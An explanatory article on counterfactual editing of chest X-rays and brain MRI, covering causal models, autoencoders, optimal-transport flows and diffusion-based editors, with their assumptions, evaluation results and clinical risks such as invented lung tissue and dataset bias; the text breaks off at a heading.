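# Counterfactual Editing of Brain MRI and Chest X-rays: Clinical Uses and Risks

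## What a counterfactual medical image is

A counterfactual medical image is a real patient's scan that a computer model has altered to show how it might have looked if one thing had been different. For example, a pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid between the two membranes around the lung. On a chest X-ray, the fluid appears as a white area low in the chest and hides the bottom edge of the lung. *CF-Seg* (Mehta, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model (a model that produces images) to show how the same X-ray would look without the effusion. In the edited image, the white area should disappear and the edge of the lung should become visible, while the ribs, the heart and the underlying shape of the lungs should stay the same.

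The original X-ray is the factual image and the altered one is the counterfactual image. The edit changes an attribute, which is a recorded property of the patient or the scan, such as age, sex, race or disease. Here the attribute is the presence of an effusion. Setting an attribute to a chosen value is an intervention, and researchers write this one as do(effusion = none).

Researchers have proposed several uses for counterfactual images. Mehta and colleagues wanted a clearer picture for software that traces the outline of the lungs. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing trainees the same chest healthy, with pneumonia and with an effusion, so they can learn which features belong to which disease. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro,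 Xia and colleagues, 2023) lists several uses in AI development, which are to explain what models do, add images of under-represented groups to training data, and make models fairer and less dependent on misleading correlations. *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* (Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues) adds predicting how a disease will progress or a treatment will work in one person.

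### What the scans show

A chest X-ray is a flat shadow picture. Air lets the rays through and appears dark, bone and fluid absorb more of them and appear pale, and everything between the front and back of the body overlaps. It is the most common medical imaging study in the world, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Doctors use it to find heart and lung disease and to check that tubes and pacemakers are in the right place.

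An effusion looks different depending on the patient's posture. When the patient is upright, the fluid sinks and blunts the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. If the patient is lying on their back, the fluid spreads out behind the lung and appears as a veil-like haze, which is harder to spot. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* reports that up to a litre can collect above the diaphragm without blunting that corner.

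Schiller, Pristoupil and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, tested how accurately radiologists can estimate the volume of an effusion from a chest X-ray. In 88 patients who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) on the same day, they measured the fluid on the CT and asked two radiologists to estimate it from the X-ray alone. The median effusion was 389 mL. On average, one radiologist was wrong by 300 mL and the other by 250 mL. Their AUCs for identifying effusions of at least 300 mL were 84% and 90%. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a reader or a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the reader gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen side of a chest with a large effusion than to a randomly chosen side without one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. The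 factual X-ray therefore leaves considerable uncertainty about the amount of fluid, and any edit has to start from that image.

Age and sex leave traces too. The network in *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis* estimated age mainly from the breastbone, collarbones, shoulders and the top of the central compartment of the chest, where the aorta stiffens and twists with age. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. A simple classifier on top of the model identified women with an AUC of 92%, patients aged 18 to 40 with 94%, and Black patients with 78%. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. An edit could therefore change the traces of race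 in an X-ray without any human reader noticing.

Structural brain MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves to build a three-dimensional picture of the brain's anatomy. Radiologists use one setting, T1-weighted, to judge the volume of the brain and the thickness of its outer layer, and another, FLAIR, to find damage in the white matter. Ageing appears mainly as shrinkage. *Characterization of Brain Volume Changes in Aging Individuals With Normal Cognition* reports that, in people with normal cognition, the whole brain lost 0.4% of its volume a year, while the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside it, grew by 1.8% a year. Male brains are about 11% larger on average across the lifespan, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Sex Differences in Human Brain Structure at Birth*. The sexes' brains also differ in ways other than size. Toews, Vázquez Romaguera and colleagues (2025), in *Representative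 scale-invariant characteristics of male and female brains in magnetic resonance images*, matched local features after normalising each for size, and still predicted sex correctly in 91.9% of 422 healthy young adults.

Alzheimer's disease causes early tissue loss in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Like aging, it also shrinks the brain and widens the ventricles, so a model used to make a brain look older may make it look more diseased as well.

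### Four kinds of image that people confuse

Suppose the X-ray with the effusion belongs to a woman of 60.

A model can generate an effusion-free chest X-ray from scratch. The image may look entirely real, but it doesn't show an actual person's chest, so a clinician can't learn anything specific to a particular patient by comparing it with that patient's X-ray.

A forecast shows the patient's chest at a later date, such as a month from now. It has to account for whatever may happen to her in the meantime, and her doctors can check it by taking an X-ray on that date.

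A counterfactual image of the patient shows her chest as it would have looked without the effusion when the original X-ray was taken. No later observation can show whether it was right. Counterfactuals are easily confused with forecasts when the attribute is age. Stanley and colleagues give the example of asking how a subject's brain would look at 75. An edit can set the age to 75 and hold the diagnosis fixed, whereas a forecast for a 60-year-old must include the chance that she develops dementia by then.

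A counterfactual explanation is an edited image that changes a classifier's output, made to show what the classifier responds to. A classifier is a model that sorts images into classes such as "effusion" and "no effusion". Many methods look for the smallest edit that changes the output, but *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) argues that the result is often not a plausible image. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) deliberately does not require realism. Its method transfers into the image the pixel values that drove the classifier's decision on similar images, and it uses no generative model.

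The patient counterfactual and the explanation can both start from the woman's X-ray and end in "no effusion" but still be different images. For example, the patient counterfactual removes all the fluid, while the explanation can leave some, because it can stop as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. In *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals* (2025), the fluid in the edited CT slices shrank as the classifier's confidence fell, which is good evidence that this classifier responded to the fluid.

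The difference is larger when a classifier responds to something other than signs of the disease. In shortcut learning, a diagnostic model relies on features that accompany a disease in its training data but are not signs of it. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital with many pneumonia patients, where a model might learn to recognise the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of every X-ray.

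For effusion, a likely shortcut is the direction of the beam. Patients with a severe effusion often cannot stand, so staff X-ray them lying down, from front to back, when they would otherwise stand them up and take the picture from back to front. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built this bias into training data at ten strengths, trained an effusion classifier on each, and then edited only the view in the test images. With no added bias, 11% of the effusion predictions changed. With the strongest bias 47% did. The AUC on real images stayed between 72% and 84% for all ten classifiers, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. (Some of the 11% may come from flaws in the edits themselves.)

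For the most biased of these classifiers, the smallest edit that flips the answer could well make the woman's X-ray look like a standing view while leaving all her fluid in place. That edit would be a very useful explanation because it exposes the shortcut, but it would be wrong as a picture of her chest without the effusion.

### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels that help clarify what a patient counterfactual requires.

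The first is association, P(y | x), which is what we learn about y from seeing x. For example, we can collect X-rays without an effusion to see what they look like. But effusions are more common in older people, so the X-rays we collect will also come from younger patients on average.

The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), which describes what X-rays would look like if nobody in the population had an effusion. Here the mix of ages stays the same, and only the effusions and their consequences disappear.

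The third is the counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′). Given that this woman had an effusion (x′) and that her X-ray looked like this (y′), how would it have looked without the effusion (x)? The counterfactual image must keep her age and everything else particular to her, even an old rib fracture.

According to Pearl, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. No number of X-rays can answer the third question without assumptions about what causes what. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues put those assumptions into a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with a function for each variable. They wrote in 2023 that few earlier deep-learning systems had tried to cover all three levels in a principled way.

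The assumptions visibly change the edited image. Without her effusion, the woman might have been well enough to stand for the X-ray, so the edited image might also need to switch to a standing view. Xing and colleagues produced edits that hold the view fixed and edits that let the effusion influence it. Which kind is correct depends on the question being asked.

### The models that draw the images

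An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from them. To edit a scan, one encodes it, changes the attribute that the decoder receives, and decodes again. A variational autoencoder uses a probability distribution over the numbers, so it can also generate new images. A hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE) does this at several levels of detail, which helps preserve fine structure in the rebuilt image.

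A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. This tends to produce sharp images. But a plain GAN has no encoder, so editing a particular patient's scan requires additional methods.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. To edit a real scan, a user turns it partly or wholly into noise, and the model then removes that noise, guided by a changed attribute or a text instruction.

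All of these models learn which features tend to occur together. On their own, they work at Pearl's first level, association. Mehta and colleagues make this criticism of earlier GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models, which produced disease-free images without explicitly modeling what causes what.

### Whose scans the models learn from

Three public collections recur in this research. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert hold chest X-rays, and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) holds brain MRI. The ADNI figures come from *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024). For the two X-ray collections, the table shows the make-up of the subsets that Wang and colleagues studied. Each subset has about 45,000 patients, all recorded as Asian, Black or White.

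| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ADNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Emergency patients at one Boston hospital, 2011–2016 | Stanford, 2002–2017 | Research volunteers, since 2004 |
| Size | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | 2,482 people |
| Mean age | 61 | 63 | 73 |
| Women | 52% | 45% | 48% |
| White | 76% | 77% | 88% |
| Black | 20% | 7% | 8% |
| Asian | 4% | 16% | 3% |

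ADNI's volunteers had an average of 16 years of education. At entry, 37% had normal cognition, 46% had mild cognitive impairment (a memory problem that doesn't disrupt daily life) and 17% had dementia. A model trained on these scans learns about ageing mostly from well-educated white Americans over 50, and its edited images contain no sign of this limitation when the patient is from a different group.

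The labels are also imperfect. For the X-rays, software extracted them from radiologists' reports, so "effusion" means roughly that a radiologist mentioned one. In ADNI's first phase, clinicians diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from symptoms and memory tests. Later brain scans for amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the disease, found none in about a quarter of the volunteers with mild dementia. An edit that adds "Alzheimer's disease" to a brain image can reproduce that diagnostic error.

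### The missing comparison

The hardest problem is that the true counterfactual scan almost never exists. The woman had an effusion when she was X-rayed, so no X-ray shows her at that moment without one. An X-ray taken after doctors drain the fluid comes close, but by then she may be sitting differently, and the lung may not have fully re-expanded. For sex or race, not even a close substitute exists. Stanley and colleagues point out that developers therefore need another way to judge whether an edit is realistic and changes what it should.

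This also limits what a doctor could learn from the edited image. Where the fluid has whited out the lung, the model fills in the area using what it has learned from other people's lungs. Cancer was the main cause of the effusion in 11% of the patients in Schiller and colleagues' study. If a tumour is hidden behind the woman's fluid, the edited X-ray may well show clear, healthy lung in its place.

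## How a causal model edits a scan

Each function in a structural causal model computes one variable of the causal graph from its direct causes, known as its parents, and from a noise term of its own:

x_k = f_k(parents of x_k, u_k)

The noise u_k stands for everything outside the graph that affects x_k. Two healthy women of the same age and race have different chest X-rays, and in the model all the difference comes from their noise. To edit one woman's scan, the model works out her noise, changes an attribute, and reruns the functions.

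De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues built a model of this kind for the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. Its graph has five variables, which are age, sex, race, disease and the image. "Disease" means pleural effusion, because they kept only patients with an effusion or with no finding at all. Arrows run from age, sex, race and disease to the image, and one more arrow runs from age to disease. Written as functions, the part that matters here is:

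disease = f_D(age, u_D)

image = f_X(age, sex, race, disease, u_X)

Changing the age changes an input to f_D, so the disease may change too, and both changes then affect the image. Changing the sex affects only f_X, so under this graph do(sex) cannot give a patient an effusion or remove one. The researchers built in this restriction by leaving out an arrow from sex to disease, so it is not evidence about whether effusions are equally common in men and women.

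The same intervention has wider effects in their brain MRI model, which they trained on single slices from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its causal graph includes brain and ventricle volumes. When they changed a 63-year-old man's sex to female, the model lowered his brain volume from 1,231 to 1,104 mL and his ventricle volume from 23.7 to 19.7 mL, then generated a slice to match.

Both models also assume that the noise terms are independent, so that no hidden factor affects two variables at once. This is doubtful for chest X-rays, because severely ill patients are more likely both to have effusions and to be X-rayed lying down. The MIMIC-CXR graph has no variable for severity of illness or posture, so the model may change the apparent view when it removes an effusion. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that any conclusion depends strictly on the assumed model being correct.

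### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps. An example of a counterfactual is how the X-ray of the 60-year-old woman with an effusion would have looked had she been 40.

**Abduction** infers her noise terms from the factual image and her recorded attributes. The noise terms here are u_D, which covers whatever besides age led to her effusion, and u_X, which covers everything about her X-ray that her attributes don't explain.

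**Action** replaces the function for age with the constant 40. No doctor could change a patient's age, and Xing and colleagues describe do(age) and do(sex) as questions about appearance rather than clinical actions.

**Prediction** runs the functions again with the new age and the old noise, first for the disease and then for the image.

The model handles the disease variable differently because the disease is either present or absent. It computes a score for each outcome from the patient's age, adds a random number to each score, and picks the outcome with the higher total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so each outcome occurs with the probability the model learned. In abduction, the model draws random numbers consistent with the observed outcome, so "effusion" must have the higher total at age 60. In prediction, it adds the same numbers to the scores for age 40 and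 again picks the higher total.

Suppose the model gives a 40% chance of an effusion at 60 and a 20% chance at 40. Half of the random draws that produce an effusion at 60 also produce one at 40, so the woman keeps her effusion in about half of her counterfactuals. A woman who has no effusion at 60 would never gain one when her age is changed to 40. The request do(age = 40) can therefore return two different X-rays of the same patient, one with fluid and one without. Seeing only the effect of age requires holding the disease constant as well.

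### How the autoencoder redraws the image

In this model, the HVAE serves as f_X, the function that generates the image. It splits the image's noise into two parts: a set of codes z and a leftover noise term ε for each pixel.

The encoder takes the factual image and attributes and infers z. For an X-ray of 192 × 192 pixels, z has 38 layers, on grids ranging from 1 × 1 to 96 × 96 cells. The coarse grids can encode the overall build of the chest, and the fine grids can encode local detail such as the edge of a rib.

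The decoder receives z and, at every level, the new attributes. For each pixel, it returns a predicted mean brightness μ and a spread σ, the typical size of the prediction error.

The codes z should contain only what the attributes do not explain. If z still contains signs that the patient is 60, the decoder receives contradictory information when the age input changes to 40. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore gave z a starting distribution that does not depend on the attributes. They found that changing an attribute could still have no effect on an edited image, even when the same attribute affected images generated from scratch. They reduced the problem with counterfactual fine-tuning, an extra round of training that rewards edits from which an attribute predictor can recover the requested value.

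The decoder never reproduces a scan perfectly, so the model also records how far each real pixel lies from the decoder's guess and carries that over to the edit:

ε = (x − μ) / σ

new pixel = new μ + new σ × ε

A pixel in the white area of the woman's effusion has a brightness of 0.62 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For her factual attributes, the decoder returns a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.04, so ε = (0.62 − 0.60) / 0.04 = 0.5, which means the pixel is half a spread brighter than the mean. After do(effusion = none), the pixel should show dark lung, so the decoder returns a lower mean of 0.40, with the same spread. The new pixel keeps the same ε, so its brightness is 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.42. If the new spread were 0.08, it would be 0.44.

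This step keeps the fine grain of the original scan, which makes the edit look like the same picture. But where fluid hid the lung, the grain comes from the fluid, and keeping it makes the invented lung tissue look more authentic than it is.

Abduction is also uncertain, since many values of z could have produced nearly the same scan. The encoder returns a probability distribution over z, and each draw from it gives a slightly different edit. For the chest X-rays, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues drew 32 samples and mapped how much each pixel varied among them. This map covers only the uncertainty about the noise. All 32 samples share the same graph and decoder, so an error in either can make them all wrong even if they vary little.

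### Direct, indirect and total effects

Changing the woman's age from 60 to 40 can alter her X-ray in two ways. Age affects the image directly, for example through the shape of the aorta, and indirectly through the effusion. The direct effect is the change in the image when her age changes but the effusion stays the same. The indirect effect is the change when her age stays at 60 but she has the effusion status she would have had at 40. The total effect includes both changes. Each effect is a difference between two images, so researchers can display it as a map of the pixels that brighten or darken.

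Here is an invented example for one pixel low in the chest, in a case where the effusion disappears at 40:

| | Effusion kept | Effusion removed |
|---|---|---|
| Age 60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Age 40 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The direct effect is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04, the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, and the total effect is 0.38 − 0.70 = −0.32. The direct and indirect effects add up to −0.34 rather than −0.32 because the effect of age on this pixel depends on whether fluid covers it.

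De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues apply the idea to the codes z instead of to the disease. They built a second version of the HVAE in which the attributes influence z, so that z itself lies on a route from the attributes to the image. With g for the decoder's output, the effects are:

- direct effect = g(new attributes, old z) − g(old attributes, old z)
- indirect effect = g(old attributes, new z) − g(old attributes, old z)
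- total effect = g(new attributes, new z) − g(old attributes, old z)

They tried this version on handwritten digits, changing the digit, its stroke thickness or its brightness. Direct-effect edits changed the requested property and kept the handwriting, while indirect-effect edits mostly changed the handwriting. Total-effect edits generally matched the request more closely than direct-effect edits, but were more likely to depart from the original.

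Their edits of real scans use the first version, and their published maps of those scans show direct effects in this sense, with z held fixed. A "direct effect" map for do(age) can therefore include an effusion that disappeared because the patient became younger. A reader could easily mistake that for an effect of age alone.

### From whole patients to single organs

Pawlowski, Coelho de Castro and Glocker introduced this design in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020). For attributes such as age and brain volume, they used normalising flows, chains of reversible functions, so abduction only requires running the chain backwards. The 2023 model still uses flows for attributes. For images, which were harder, the 2020 model used a small variational autoencoder at low resolution and set the pixel spread close to zero. According to De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues,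 this made the decoder almost reversible, but the model generated poor images from scratch and could not represent uncertainty in abduction. Replacing the small autoencoder with an HVAE addressed both problems. On the handwritten digits, the average error in the brightness of edited strokes fell from 9.6 to 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

These models all change attributes of the whole patient or scan. A researcher may instead want to change only one structure, for example to enlarge the heart. They could draw the new outline by hand, but this is tedious, and it is unclear where an outline belongs in a causal graph. They could also add the structure's area to the graph as a number and fine-tune the model with a regressor, a network that estimates that area from the image. But the regressor may have learned the wrong cue. If it estimates lung area partly from brightness, the image model can bring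 the estimate closer to the target by changing the brightness of the whole chest.

*Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) introduces Seg-CFT, which replaces the regressor with a segmentation network, a model that outlines organs. During fine-tuning, the image model produces an edit, and the segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to, say, the left lung. These probabilities add up to the lung's area, and training penalises the difference between this area and the requested one. To reduce this penalty, the image model has to move the outline of the lung. The user still enters a single number, and the finished model no longer needs the segmentation network.

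The model was trained on 61,714 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection. A separately trained segmentation network measured the areas of structures in the edited images. The table shows the average error in the area of the structure each edit was meant to change.

| Structure changed | No fine-tuning | Regressor | Seg-CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 16.1% | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| Right lung | 16.9% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
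| Heart | 14.2% | 11.8% | 8.5% |

An error of 10% is still large. In one patient the left lung covered 9,368 pixels, and the researchers requested 6,089, a reduction of 35%. A typical error on that request would be about 600 pixels, nearly a fifth of the intended change.

For the organs that should have stayed the same, Seg-CFT barely improved on the regressor. When the left lung changed, the error in the right lung's area was 2.1% with Seg-CFT and 2.2% with the regressor. However, the example images show the regressor version altering pixels well outside the chosen organ, which area measurements can miss. Seg-CFT's advantage was clearer on CT images of coronary arteries, where editing the soft plaque in the artery wall also disturbed the area of the channel that carries the blood. The regressor roughly doubled the error in that area, from 5.8 mm² without fine-tuning to 12.6 mm², while the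 error with Seg-CFT was 6.3 mm².

Seg-CFT controls how much of a structure there is but not where. In *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) divided each artery into near, middle and far segments and measured the areas separately in each. When they changed the width of the channel in the far segment, the error there was 80 without fine-tuning, 67 with a regressor and 19 with the new method. For hard plaque in the middle segment, the new method was hardly better than the regressor (8.95 against 9.07). They tested it only on coronary CT, so it is unknown whether it could, for instance, enlarge an effusion at the base of one lung.

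Both papers treat the structures as causally independent of one another, apart from shared causes such as age and sex in the chest X-ray model. But real organs share a limited space, and an enlarged heart covers part of the left lung on an X-ray. A request to enlarge the heart and leave the visible lung area unchanged may therefore describe a chest that could not exist.

### Different models, different counterfactuals

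A causal model's counterfactuals can be wrong even if its graph is right and it reproduces the training data perfectly, because another model can fit the same data equally well and produce different counterfactuals. A counterfactual is identifiable if all models that satisfy the stated assumptions and fit the data produce the same result.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, give an example with a single number. We can think of it as the size of a person's ventricles, measured once per person. In young people the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in old people between 1 and 2. The noise u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here are three models:

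| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | u | 1 + u |
| Model B | 1 − u | 2 − u |
| Model C | u | 2 − u |

All three models produce exactly the same data. For a young person with a value of 0.8, Model A gives u = 0.8 and predicts that her value would have been 1.8 had she been old. Model B gives u = 0.2 and also predicts 1.8. Model C gives u = 0.8 but predicts 1.2.

Models A and B agree because both preserve rank. The woman's ventricles are larger than those of 80% of young people, and in the counterfactual they are larger than those of 80% of old people. Model C reverses the order, so the young people with the largest ventricles would have had the smallest in old age. That seems biologically implausible, but no number of additional measurements of this kind would rule it out, so we have to assume that ranks are preserved.

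This assumption is enough for a single number, but an X-ray of 192 × 192 pixels is a list of 36,864 numbers, and such lists have no obvious ranking. Requiring the image's function to be reversible is not enough either. A cloud of Gaussian noise looks the same after any rotation, so a model could rotate the noise by one angle for young patients and by another for old ones. The images it generates would have the same distribution as before, but each patient's counterfactual would change.

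De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that when the HVAE's starting distribution for z is independent of the attributes, training is not guaranteed to recover the true model even with unlimited data, and that several values of z may explain a scan equally well.

### What optimal transport adds

The 2025 paper generalises rank preservation to images. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, as one might move a heap of sand into a hole of a given shape. Here the heap is the noise, the hole is the distribution of images for given attributes, and the cost is the squared distance that each point travels. The mathematician Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one map T achieves the lowest cost, and that for any two noise values u₁ and u₂ it satisfies

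(T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

In one dimension, this means that a larger noise value never gives a smaller output, so order is preserved. In many dimensions, it means that the step between two outputs never points against the step between their inputs. This rules out rotating the noise differently for each age.

"Dynamic" refers to moving the points gradually. A neural network learns a velocity for every point, and the noise flows along these velocities until it becomes an image. For abduction, the model runs the flow backwards from the factual image with the factual attributes, and then runs it forwards with the new attributes for prediction.

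De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the data then determine a single counterfactual for each image and intervention, on four assumptions:

- No hidden factor affects both the attributes and the image.
- The noise has as many dimensions as the image.
- The noise and the images have well-behaved distributions, with positive, bounded densities on bounded regions without holes or dents.
- The image's function is the optimal transport map from a fixed noise distribution.

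The result also extends to some cases with hidden common causes, provided the data include a suitable extra variable, such as one through which an attribute has its whole effect.

The last assumption selects one model from the many that fit the data, but nothing in the data shows that ageing or disease changes bodies in the way that moves pixels the shortest distance. The paper compares rank preservation to the assumption in epidemiology that exposure to a risk factor never lowers anyone's risk of disease, and notes that whether rank preservation is appropriate depends on the context. The theorem shows only that the answer is unique, so the case that it is true has to come from medical knowledge.

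The researchers tested the theory on a problem with known answers. Each data point lies on an ellipse, where the point's angle is the attribute and the ellipse's shape is the noise. Given one point, the model has to find the others on the same ellipse. An earlier reversible model had an average error of 607%, compared with 2.3% for a standard flow and 0.8% for the optimal transport flow.

During training, their method pairs noise with data in small batches, choosing the pairs that are closest together. If a batch mixes different attribute values, the pairing links the noise to the attributes, which the method assumes are independent. A version trained on such mixed batches still reconstructed the original points accurately, but its counterfactuals were off by 47%. The correct version forms each batch from examples with the same attributes.

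The chest X-ray experiments used the same MIMIC-CXR graph and data split as in 2023, with patients of similar age in each batch. The flow needed no counterfactual fine-tuning and was much better than the HVAE at undoing its own edits. After an attribute was changed and then changed back, the average pixel error was 0.5 for the flow and 2.9 for the HVAE. The flow had to be calculated precisely to achieve this, and with only 50 steps its error rose to 20.6.

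Results were mixed for effectiveness, which is how far the edited image shows the requested value. After do(age), the attribute predictor's error was higher than on real images by 0.8 years for the flow and 0.4 years for the fine-tuned HVAE. The paper highlights a large improvement for race. After do(race), the predictor's AUC differed from its value on real images by less than 0.1 percentage points for the flow and by 8.6 points for the HVAE. But the 8.6-point figure compares AUCs from two different predictors. It subtracts the HVAE's AUC in the 2023 paper (86.7%) from the AUC on real images in the 2025 paper (95.3%), and the 2023 predictor reached only 75.0% on real images. At least part of the gap probably comes from the change of predictor.

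How much optimal transport contributed is also unclear. A plain flow without it did better when disease was changed (an AUC of 93.0% against 92.1%) and worse when race was changed (93.1% against 95.3%). The researchers suggest that there may be hidden common causes, or that batches of 64 images were too small to approximate the optimal map. In either case, the X-ray model does not fully meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers also say that good scores on such tests do not establish causal validity.

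More recent work has partly given up the guarantee in exchange for sharper images. Xing and colleagues' 2026 flow operates on a compressed version of the X-ray instead of its pixels. This allows higher resolution, but the flow is reversible only within the compressed version and cannot recover detail that the compression discards. If compression removes a faint rib fracture, the fracture will be missing from every counterfactual of that patient.

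## How diffusion models edit a scan from a text prompt

The causal models described so far need a causal graph and a table of each training image's attributes. A text-guided editor needs only captions, and users can request any change they can describe in a sentence, such as "chest X-ray with no pleural effusion". Developers can start with an image generator trained on millions of captioned pictures and train it further on X-rays. But a caption leaves out most of what a causal graph would specify, so the edited image may not be the counterfactual the user intended.

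### From scan to noise and back

Several of these editors build on Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model with three parts. An autoencoder turns an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and back. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. A denoising network uses the encoded prompt to estimate the noise in a noisy latent.

Removing the effusion from the 60-year-old woman's X-ray takes four steps:

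1. The autoencoder compresses her X-ray into a latent z.
2. The program mixes z with random noise ε, which gives z_t = √ᾱ_t × z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises from 0 to 1,000.
3. The network estimates the noise under the new prompt, "no pleural effusion", and the program removes a little of it. This repeats, often 50 times, until no noise is left.
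4. The autoencoder turns the result back into an X-ray.

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) starts its edits from step 599. On the usual Stable Diffusion noise schedule, ᾱ is about 0.16 there, so the noisy latent is 0.4 times the latent of the woman's X-ray plus 0.92 times the noise. The coarse layout of her chest is still faintly present, and the network fills in the rest.

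A program can invert the sampling process instead of adding random noise in step 2. This requires a sampler without randomness, such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model). At each step, DDIM uses the estimated noise to estimate the clean latent, then mixes that latent with the same noise at a slightly lower level. Running these steps in reverse turns the scan into a specific noise pattern. Denoising that pattern under the original prompt should rebuild nearly the same scan. To edit the scan, the program denoises the pattern under the new prompt.

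Inversion serves as the abduction step, because the noise pattern stores what is particular to this patient. It is only approximate because the noise estimate changes slightly from one noise level to the next, and the resulting errors add up over the steps. Xing and colleagues also point out that a diffusion model approaches pure noise without reaching it, so the pattern can retain traces of the original image. If those include traces of the effusion, they interfere with the edit requested in the new prompt.

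### How much noise to add

*SDEdit* (2021) introduced the method of adding noise and then removing it. Meng, He and colleagues used it to turn crude paintings into realistic photographs, and found that more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the painting. Starting between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise worked well. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between input and output, and this limit grows with the amount of noise.

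The same trade-off applies to the woman's X-ray. If too little noise is added, the white area low in her chest remains visible and the network rebuilds the effusion. Too much noise erases the outline of her lungs and the spacing of her ribs, and the network replaces them with a plausible chest that isn't hers. There may be no good setting in between, because noise hides fine detail before coarse shapes, so enough noise to remove a large effusion will probably also erase an old rib fracture. The noise range that suited paintings is therefore a poor guide for X-rays.

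In *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trace both kinds of failure to attention, the mechanism by which each part of the image draws on the other parts and on the prompt. Large structures settle early in denoising and then influence the whole image, while a small lesion produces only a weak signal. Their method uses organ outlines to limit the influence of large structures and to strengthen the effect of the disease words in the correct part of the lung. Removing the limit lowered a structural similarity score from 0.80 to 0.76, and removing the strengthening lowered the score for showing the requested disease from 0.71 to 0.66.

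Afaq and Raza's editor denoises the scan twice in parallel, once with an empty prompt and once with the instruction. At every step, a learned gate selects which version to follow at each location. The program then pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. Pasting reduced the average pixel error in areas that should have stayed the same from 0.0190 to 0.0075, so copying accounts for much of the editor's ability to preserve the original scan. However, it can't show that the edited region was the right one.

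### Turning up the prompt

A diffusion model often follows its prompt too weakly. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, so a single network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. During editing, the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

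guided noise = ε(z, no prompt) + s × [ε(z, prompt) − ε(z, no prompt)]

Suppose the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.30 without the prompt and 0.34 with it. A scale s of 0 ignores the prompt and gives 0.30, and a scale of 1 gives 0.34. A scale of 3, which Afaq and Raza use, gives 0.42, and a scale of 7.5, which Zhang and colleagues use, gives 0.60. According to *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026), scales above 1 can make images match the prompt better but vary less.

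In theory, guidance favours images in proportion to p(image) × p(prompt | image)^s. A high scale therefore favours images from which the prompt would be very easy to guess. This helps a faint disease to appear, but it can also turn a request for an effusion into a textbook case. And the formula exaggerates every difference between the two estimates, whatever its origin. If X-rays with "effusion" in the caption come from older patients, guidance also strengthens the signs of age. (One variant gives separate groups of attributes their own scales to limit this.)

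### PRISM

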